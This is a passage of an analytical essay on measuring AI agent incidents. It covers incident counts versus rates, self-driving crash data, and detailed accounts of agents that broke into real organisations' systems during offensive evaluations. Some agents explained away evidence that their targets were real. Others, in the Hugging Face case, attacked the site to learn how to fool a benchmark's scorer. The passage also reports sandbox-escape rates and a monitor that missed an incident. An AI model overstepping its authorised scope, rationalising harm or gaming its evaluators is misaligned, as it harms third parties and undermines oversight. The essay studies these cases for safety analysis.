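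The aviation system also protects people who report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional, non-criminal violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA removes the names of people and airlines before it releases a report, so nobody can use its database to rank airlines by their number of mistakes. AI developers publish under their own names and have no comparable protection for what they post on their websites.

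## What can a count show without a rate?

A developer's score on Felony Bench depends on five factors multiplied together:

Expected entries = runs × share of runs with a path to a real system × chance that the agent acts on it × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The first two factors together give the exposure. Only the chance of acting describes the model's own tendency, and even that depends partly on the task. To learn about a model from its developer's score, a reader has to know the other four factors or have good reason to think they were similar across developers.

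The two developers in this table are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with a path to a real system | 1% | 0.5% |
| Exposed runs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that the agent acts | 1% | 10% |
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disclosure | 100% | 100% |
| Expected score | 8 | 1 |

B's model is ten times as prone to act as A's, but B's score is one eighth of A's. Both had ten incidents, so the difference in score comes entirely from detection. If B searched as thoroughly as A, its score would also be 8. The equal scores would still not show the difference between the models, because A had ten times as many exposed runs.

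Better detection can raise a real score in the same way. Anthropic's July search added 3 points without any change in its models.

The formula assumes that each incident becomes one entry, which often isn't true, and that a single average can represent all of a developer's runs. But a developer may watch its riskiest runs most closely, so exposure and detection can rise together.

### Four in 100,000, or one in twelve?

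Two published figures look like the missing rate, but one is nearly two thousand times as high as the other. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%.

Internet access is a much better explanation for this gap than a difference between models. AISI allowed internet access on purpose, so all 122 runs had a path to real systems. Anthropic's total covers runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, but most of its cyber evaluations take place offline. A difference between models is a poor explanation because Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for one of Anthropic's three incidents and nine of AISI's ten runs.

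Nobody can properly compare the two rates without knowing how many of the 141,006 runs had a working connection, and Anthropic hasn't said. If 73 did, the rates would be the same. If 10,000 did, AISI's rate would still be more than 100 times Anthropic's.

The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted 6 runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI's 10 include failed attempts and other unsanctioned behaviour. AISI's agents didn't break into any organisation, so by Anthropic's standard AISI's count would be 0 in 122, and Anthropic would have the higher rate.

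A developer can also make its rate look much lower by searching more material. In September, Anthropic reported seven runs with break-ins after scanning about 481 million transcripts. That is about 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, although the company had found one more incident. The extra transcripts make a poor denominator because in many of them Claude presumably never had a chance to break into anything.

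### How much could be luck?

Two developers with identical models, exposure and monitoring would still often get different scores by chance. The standard model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given long-run average. Statisticians can work backwards from a count to the range of averages that could plausibly have produced it.

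| Count | Exact 95% interval for the long-run average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |

For example, if the true average were 3.5, a count of 8 or more would occur about 2.5% of the time. If it were 15.8, a count of 8 or fewer would be just as rare. The intervals allow only for chance and don't correct for incidents that nobody found or disclosed.

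Anthropic has a score of 8 and Meta has a score of 1. Suppose the two companies had the same exposure, their models had the same tendency to misbehave, and their incidents were equally likely to come to light. Each of the nine points would then be as likely to belong to one company as the other, like nine tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would be 20 in 512, or 3.9%, which is just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

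The difference looks real by this calculation, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two averages runs from about 1.1 to more than 300. The 3.9% is also too low for anyone who chose this pair after seeing the scores, because five developers make ten possible pairs, and some will look far apart by chance.

A bigger problem is that the test treats the nine points as independent. Four of Anthropic's came from one AISI test, where a single agent was behind most of the behaviour. Merging related points weakens the result considerably:

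| Unit | Anthropic | Meta | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the site | 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
| Points, with the AISI test as one | 5 | 1 | 22% |
| Rows in the table | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |

Counting rows probably understates the evidence, since one of Anthropic's rows covers three break-ins by different models in different scenarios. But even the middle line, which merges only the points that most obviously belong together, is well short of statistical significance.

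The assumption of equal exposure is also generous. If Anthropic had twice as many exposed runs as Meta, it would get at least eight of the nine points about 14% of the time, even if the two companies' models behaved identically. Neither company has published its number of exposed runs.

The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI also doesn't show that their models are equally prone to such behaviour. Even if exposure were equal and the points were independent, scores of 8 and 8 would be compatible with either company having an average three times the other's.

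### What does zero rule out?

A count of zero becomes useful once someone reports how many runs it covers. If an agent has a chance *p* of acting in each of *n* independent runs, the probability that it never acts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. Zero incidents in 100 exposed runs therefore makes a rate above about 3% unlikely. A tester would need about 30,000 exposed runs without an incident to make a rate above 1 in 10,000 unlikely.

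Five of the models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Together, those runs rule out an average rate above about 7%, with 95% confidence. The evidence about any one model is much weaker, because each had only about nine runs on average. A model that takes such actions in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of taking none in nine runs.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. If testers notice only one in ten, the limit becomes 30 divided by *n*. If a developer knows about incidents and doesn't disclose them, as with Google's count of 0 in August, the calculation is invalid however many runs there are.

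### Why the count goes up

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks that people carried out with AI in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. This rise is too large to be due to chance, but these are counts of published reports. More attackers may be using AI, investigators may have become better at recognising it, or security firms may be more eager to write about it. All three are probably true to some extent.

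A rising tally of agents acting without permission is ambiguous in the same way, because developers are running more agents and giving them longer tasks. Anthropic says the seven runs behind its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident in any given hour, it has about a 3% chance of causing one in a 30-hour run. Moving from one-hour to 30-hour runs would therefore raise the number of incidents per run almost thirtyfold, even if the hourly risk stayed the same. For long tasks, hours are a better measure of exposure than runs.

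The count also rises when people search more, sometimes because they find incidents from months long past, as with Anthropic's January break-in. Charting incidents by the date they happened puts these cases in the right month, but the latest months will show too few because people haven't found all their incidents yet.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days between event and report for the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. They propose correcting the counts for delay, exposure and media attention, much as health agencies do with disease reports, but conclude that the statistics still need expert judgement.

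Press attention affects how many incidents are recorded and which companies they involve. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with the risks companies disclose to US regulators, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Among companies registered with the US securities regulator, only Alphabet has more incidents in the study's data than OpenAI, which isn't registered. Both companies' products are among the most widely used and written about, so we would expect high counts even if the products were no worse than others.

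Specialist lists have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public cases of agent failures, gets its largest block of records from one independent research site, so its counts partly depend on how much that site publishes. According to the registry, people also seldom report the controls that worked.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tried to correct for growth in use by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, and found that usage was rising substantially faster. If incident reporting kept pace with usage, this would mean that problems per use were falling. But the comparison has only three annual data points, and its incident index mixes near misses with actual harm. Its usage index relies mainly on consumer products, although the report is mostly about businesses and agents. The finding is a reasonable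 warning against reading a rising count as a rising rate, but it's weak evidence that agents are getting safer.

### Counting crashes and counting miles

Self-driving cars are a better test of how much a denominator matters, because one company publishes its mileage. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles they drive. NHTSA therefore cautions that its figures are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has on the road or how far they travel.

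Several companies, such as the car's manufacturer and its operator, may also have to report the same crash. For this reason, NHTSA says the total number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) turned these reports into a rate in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and combined those about the same crash, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded cases such as crashes on private property or with a human driving, leaving 736.

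Companies had to report even very light contact, while human drivers often don't tell the police about a minor crash. To make the two sets of reports comparable, the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10.

A tally would rank Waymo worst, with 89 crashes. Of those, 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The other companies might have had higher or lower rates than Waymo, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can know how common their crashes are without their mileage.

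The effect is just as clear over time. Waymo's driverless crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its mileage roughly quadrupled, so its rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Someone looking only at the count would have thought the cars were getting more dangerous. The fall in the rate could be chance, since the numbers are fairly small, but there is no sign in the data that crashes per mile went up.

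A small count can establish little, even when the mileage is known. In Austin, for example, Waymo had two crashes, a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. The Poisson interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high.

The study has weaknesses that would also affect a rate for AI agents. Waymo supplies its own mileage, and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Miles also differ in how risky they are. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways for both Waymo and the human drivers, but they had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust any further. Tasks for AI agents, such as a cyber evaluation and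 a request to summarise a web page, differ at least as much as two kinds of road.

A change in the rules can also create a false trend. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the property damage threshold above which companies must report a crash. A fall in reports after that date could simply mean that companies no longer had to report the smallest crashes.

Compulsory and press-based records also differ greatly. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports, with the collision reports that companies testing in California must file. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means the two were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the database, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The comparison is a little unfair because the database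 also covers incidents outside California, but the press record was clearly a poor guide to what the companies had to report.

They also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven autonomously in California. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile fell, which they take as a sign that the number of incidents was due to growth in driving rather than growing risk. That is plausible, but a trend at least as strong would appear about 27% of the time if the rate weren't changing.

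Companies testing self-driving cars in California have also filed reports on disengagements, when a human supervisor takes over or the system hands back control. Dividing these by mileage gives a rate, but the rate still depends on the supervisor as well as the car. A cautious supervisor who takes over early makes the car look worse than one who waits. An AI developer that stopped its agents at the first suspicious step and recorded every case would have the same disadvantage.

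### The mix of incidents

A list of crashes can show what kinds of crash occur, even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the federal reports to compare the mix of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) with the mix among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

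Jang says this can't establish whether driverless cars crash more or less often. It also had to account for how companies file their reports. For example, selecting only crashes listed as having no driver or operator produced a sample that was 99.8% Waymo, because Cruise listed a remote operator even when nobody was in the car.

The same approach could help with AI incidents, for instance to find out how often agents stop once they realise a target is real, but only if the list contained a fair sample of incidents. Car companies had to report minor scrapes along with serious crashes, but AI developers mostly choose which agent incidents to publish. If they publish the alarming cases and leave out those in which the agent stopped, as Google did until September, the agents on the list will look more reckless than they are.

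## Do the incidents reveal the model or the test?

Only one of the four break-ins by Anthropic's models ended because the model realised its victim was real. Opus 4.7 kept going until the site it was attacking stopped responding, Mythos 5 ran out of time, and an early version of Opus 4.6 used up its budget. The model that stopped, an internal research model, usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had recognised the company.

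All four models can still be defended. Their testers had turned off the usual safeguards and told them to break into a machine. The prompt wrongly said they had no internet access and set no limits on the search. Testers fill capture-the-flag exercises with realistic companies and documents, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one, as Anthropic argued in July. On this view, an agent that finds a company's website has good reason to think it belongs to the exercise, and attacking it is what the testers asked for. This view holds the testers responsible for the flawed prompt and the open connection.

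People who hold the opposing view accept all of this but still blame the model. A prompt is only one piece of evidence about where an agent is, and a sound agent drops a false belief when it gets better evidence. If a human penetration tester hired to attack a company's systems found strangers' records where the client had promised dummy data, she would be expected to stop and call the client, whatever the contract said about the network. No prompt can cover every fault in a test, so the agent has to use good judgement when the rest of the setup fails. Anthropic holds its models to this standard too.

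These views differ on two factual questions: whether the agents had enough evidence to know that their victims were real, and whether knowing that would have stopped them.

### Anthropic changes its reading

On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that its models had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. This was an important part of its case that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models then known to be involved had stopped, whereas the oldest, Opus 4.7, had recognised a real company and carried on. It cautioned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

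In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this and found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic, which had been in a hurry to disclose, said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because its only evidence was Claude's own statements.

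Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. The new reading is therefore that the models were at fault as well as the tests. It is more credible than the July one, partly because it counts against the company's own product. Some coverage kept to the older view. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, says that the environment lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it", although the assessment calls into question whether Mythos 5 did believe it.

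Anthropic used several methods to look for evidence beyond the models' own statements. Its staff showed fresh copies of a model the outputs it had received during the attack, one at a time and without the surrounding events. They cut transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and collected many answers. They edited transcripts and re-ran the model from the edited point to see whether its actions changed. They also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Most of this work covers three of the incidents, because Anthropic found the one with the early Opus 4.6 much later.

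### Opus 4.7 assumes it has permission

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat app. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else belonging to the company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded all its users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted an account.

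The model correctly identified the company as real. Its reasoning described the site's 433 users as real, and in follow-up questioning its answers described the company as real 89% of the time and stated that the model had authorisation 75% of the time. When asked what kind of system this was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

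The model thought it might be deleting a stranger's data but did nothing to find out, which is hard to excuse. Its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When staff asked who had given permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission. This admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions strongly suggested the answer.

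### Mythos 5 explains the evidence away

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers could plausibly have intended this solution, which counts in the model's favour. But the plan was acceptable only inside a simulation, and the model recognised this early. At action 81 of 1,881, it noted that the package registry's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, it doubted the genuine authorities that had certified its connections and took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

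Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs from the attack to be likely signs of a real system. During the attack, the model clearly read the evidence that way only 1% of the time. It attributed the evidence to the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question in the remaining 27%.

Some of this gap is justified. The fresh copies hadn't read a prompt saying that there was no internet, and an agent with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence that it isn't in one. But many weak signs can together outweigh the prompt. Suppose the prompt made the model 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each sign of reality was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds in favour of the real internet would be 2^10 to 99, or about 10 to 1. The signs in the transcript overlap, so ten might not have been enough, but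 there were far more than ten.

Mythos 5 kept its belief that it was in a simulation by treating contrary evidence as part of the simulation. When real security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors. If a model assumes that a simulation can contain anything, hardly any observation can count against the belief that it is in one. Mythos 5 also never tested this belief systematically, even while it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of any exercise.

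The model's answers to follow-up questions suggest that the belief hardened after the decision. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 that share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. When staff described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and staff asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

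These contradictions don't prove that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief also give inconsistent answers about it.

### The research model stops once

The internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and tested whether it was real, writing about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on the question. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

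Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had said so of 31%. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke. In the original run, the model went on to break into a company's system, which it believed was another competitor's target. More than 400 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

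The most encouraging result in Anthropic's July report was that the model backed off, but that result came from a single run. In re-runs from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that it might still have stopped eventually. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If it tends to repeat its earlier decision, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

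The same experiments also produced the best evidence that the test was to blame. In one set of re-runs, staff told the model it could end a task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. It then quit every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. When staff started the re-runs from a later point, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. If the model had had this option from the start, it would probably never have attacked anyone.

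### The early Opus 4.6 tries to quit

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, separate from the open internet connection. The model tried to give up seven more times. During the same run, it got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

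Unlike Mythos 5 and the research model, it never claimed to be in a simulation. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the systems as part of the exercise, and in 1% it suggested that they might belong to someone unrelated. It never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment and is less worried about this case than the others, largely because of the model's attempts to quit. Those attempts count in its favour, but it could have left other people's computers alone even if it couldn't end the task.

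### Would knowing have stopped them?

The re-runs of edited transcripts bear most directly on this question. Staff picked a point just before or during the attack, changed what the model had seen, and had it continue from there many times. An AI grader then checked whether the model still took the action being studied.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Share of re-runs in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
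| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
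| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

For Opus 4.7, "going on" means contacting the real site. For Mythos 5 it means acting outside the sandbox, and for the research model it means failing to back off within ten actions. Because these measures differ, the figures show how each model responded to a change but can't be used to rank the three models.

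The result for Mythos 5 is the most damaging in Anthropic's assessment. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of the re-runs with hints, compared with about 11% of those without, but its actions stayed the same. In one re-run, it noted that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless". People normally expect someone who suspects he is about to harm a stranger to stop, even if he isn't certain.

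However, an unmistakable statement stopped all three models from attacking the real target, although Mythos 5 went looking for a simulated place to publish its package in 22% of those re-runs. When staff replaced the research model's mixed evidence with clear signs that the internet was real, the model similarly attacked nothing but always began to search for other targets that might be simulated.

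A clear instruction also becomes less effective as the model continues working. Staff inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the research model.

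This weakens the argument that a better prompt would have been enough, since a sentence at the start of a run may have little effect a thousand actions later. But it doesn't refute the argument, because the reminder came when the model was already close to a harmful action, and a scope stated at the outset might have kept it from approaching that action.

### How much these methods can establish

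The evidence from activations is the weakest. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It picked up words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called the environment simulated (11.6%) than in a matched comparison (8.2%).

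Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and found a stable signal of rationalisation in 103 of them, or 4%. But the first tool's descriptions can be false. A model arguing that it is in a simulation is, in a plain sense, justifying continuing, so the description may only restate the text. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own.

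Answers to follow-up questions depend heavily on wording and timing. Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world impact most often, in 88% of answers, when asked shortly after it chose its plan. In another experiment, which asked just before that point, the figure was 10%. AI graders classified most of the answers, and Anthropic could check only some by hand. It is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

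Re-runs start from a transcript in which the model has usually already done something wrong, and it may simply continue in the same way. Anthropic also chose the starting points because of what happened next. The 45% for Mythos 5 is the rate at one dangerous moment in one run. It doesn't measure how often the model gets into such a position, and most of its runs presumably never do.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising, because relying on the models' statements misled the company in July. Its monitoring has the same weakness. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when staff showed it only the actions and their results.

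METR could provide an outside check on all this. Its agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. But METR had apparently not published its findings by early November, and two of its other publications are easy to mistake for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

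### Hugging Face: agents that knew

It is harder to excuse the agents that attacked Hugging Face by saying that nobody had told them the limits. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' instructions made it clear that they should exploit the target only through one specified vulnerability, and that any other approach would fail. The agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical.

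The agents wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the flag, or correct answer, for any task within four hours. But they inferred from the paper describing the benchmark that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in an unintended way. They hoped that records of other tests on Hugging Face would help them fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags.

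Of 533 agents on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one refused and called another agent's activity malicious in its reasoning, which appears on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

The test also contributed a great deal. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. Some agents had enough budget to run for days, and they could leave messages through a shared software store. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

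The finding on motive is based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and to one another, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. That evidence is somewhat stronger here because it matches how the agents divided their work, much of which went into deceiving the scorer. But the investigators couldn't re-run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The AI agents that helped them read the transcripts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, and often adopted the perspective of the agents in the transcripts.

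OpenAI's terms for the investigation excluded the questions that matter most for judging whether the model tends to misbehave. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should cover training causes and more severe behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong page accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation while demanding extremely restrictive terms. The terms did limit the investigation, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time.

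### Unreleased models and products

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Two of Anthropic's four incidents also involved models that customers never had: a research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. The other two involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as production models. According to the July report, the three models Anthropic then knew about had all completed safety training. The incidents therefore can't be dismissed as the behaviour of unfinished prototypes.

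An unfinished model can be a poor guide to the finished one. Anthropic scored several of its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it, while Mythos 5.1's hardly changed, going from 1.9 to 1.6. Only a test of the released version can show whether a fault found in an early version is still there.

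Training affects how the model behaves. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Staff later gave a half-trained Mythos 5 a wider range of these tasks, and that version's biased reasoning averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Because both versions faced the same test scenarios, the difference is good evidence that the fault lies partly in the model.

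Training may also explain why the models so readily assumed they were in a simulation. Many training tasks use mock websites and applications. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the site was fake. Anthropic suspects that training on mock sites biases its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the model made the error in the incident, but it learned the underlying tendency in earlier artificial environments.

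Released models also come with safeguards. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers from three of its products on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have blocked each incident near the start, probably because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. The classifier in the automatic mode of Claude Code, a coding tool, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would see, but a better guide to what customers and employees who use the models without the classifiers would see.

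### Which situations the incidents describe

The re-runs show how much a model's tendency depends on its situation. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company's site or read from it in 69% of re-runs with one transcript and in none with another, although the transcripts differed only in a message from the operator. Each rate measures the model's tendency only in the circumstances of that transcript.

Anthropic's four incidents involved a lone agent on a long offensive task. It couldn't reach its goal by the intended route, it was wrongly told in its prompt that there was no internet, and nobody had defined the scope or was watching. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had stricter instructions and could talk to one another, and many of them had impossible tasks.

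These conditions are unusual, but they also occur outside laboratories. A company that uses an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network gives it an offensive task, perhaps for many hours and with reduced safeguards, and the agent may be able to reach other people's real systems. Such a company has good reason to state the scope, repeat it during the run and make sure the agent can give up.

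The incidents are much weaker evidence of how an assistant that books appointments or summarises web pages would behave. Anthropic thinks this kind of misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. The Australian gym booking and the false police tip show that agents also overstep in everyday tasks, but nobody has published comparable re-runs of either case. The four break-ins can't show which of Anthropic's models is the most reckless, because each model faced different faults. Anthropic has since tested several models in simulations of the same scenarios.

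## What happens when different models face the same situation?

When Anthropic put its models into a simulated version of the summer's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages are much better evidence about the models than tally scores, because all three models had the same kind of task and the same opportunities to cause harm.

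A common test fixes four of the five factors behind a developer's score on a tally, leaving only the chance that the model acts to vary. Every model gets the same number of runs with the same temptation in each, a grader checks every transcript, and the tester publishes every rate. If one model misbehaves far more often than another, the cause is either luck or a difference between the models, and more runs make luck a less likely explanation.

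The tester also has to keep the instructions and the pressure the same for every model, since these can matter more than the choice of model. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a test by the data company Scale, the University of Maryland and others. It gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful method 2.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, while the average was 18.6%. Under maximum pressure, o3's rate rose to 10.5%, and when the testers also gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, it reached 40.3%. A tester who compared that last figure with the 18.6% average would wrongly conclude that o3 was about twice as likely as the average model to choose the harmful method.

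### Anthropic rebuilds the incidents

Anthropic built three scenarios and ran eight released models through them using its standard auditing software, in which an AI auditor simulates the model's environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

In the capture-the-flag scenario, a fault in the exercise means the only solution lies outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Severely harmful actions include faking an identity, planting a malicious software package, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. In the second scenario, the model can't finish an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

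| Model | Capture the flag: severe harm | Coding work: attempted escape | Hugging Face: attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures apparently come from 150 runs per model, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points either way. Mythos 5 is too far above the others for chance to explain the gap, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, did slightly better on this test than the newer Opus 5. Anthropic has reservations about using these tests to rank its models precisely.

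The models rank differently in the coding scenario. In the caption, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but the chart shows 70% for Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other released models across the replications is too strong, because Mythos 5 is an outlier in one scenario but close to several older models in another.

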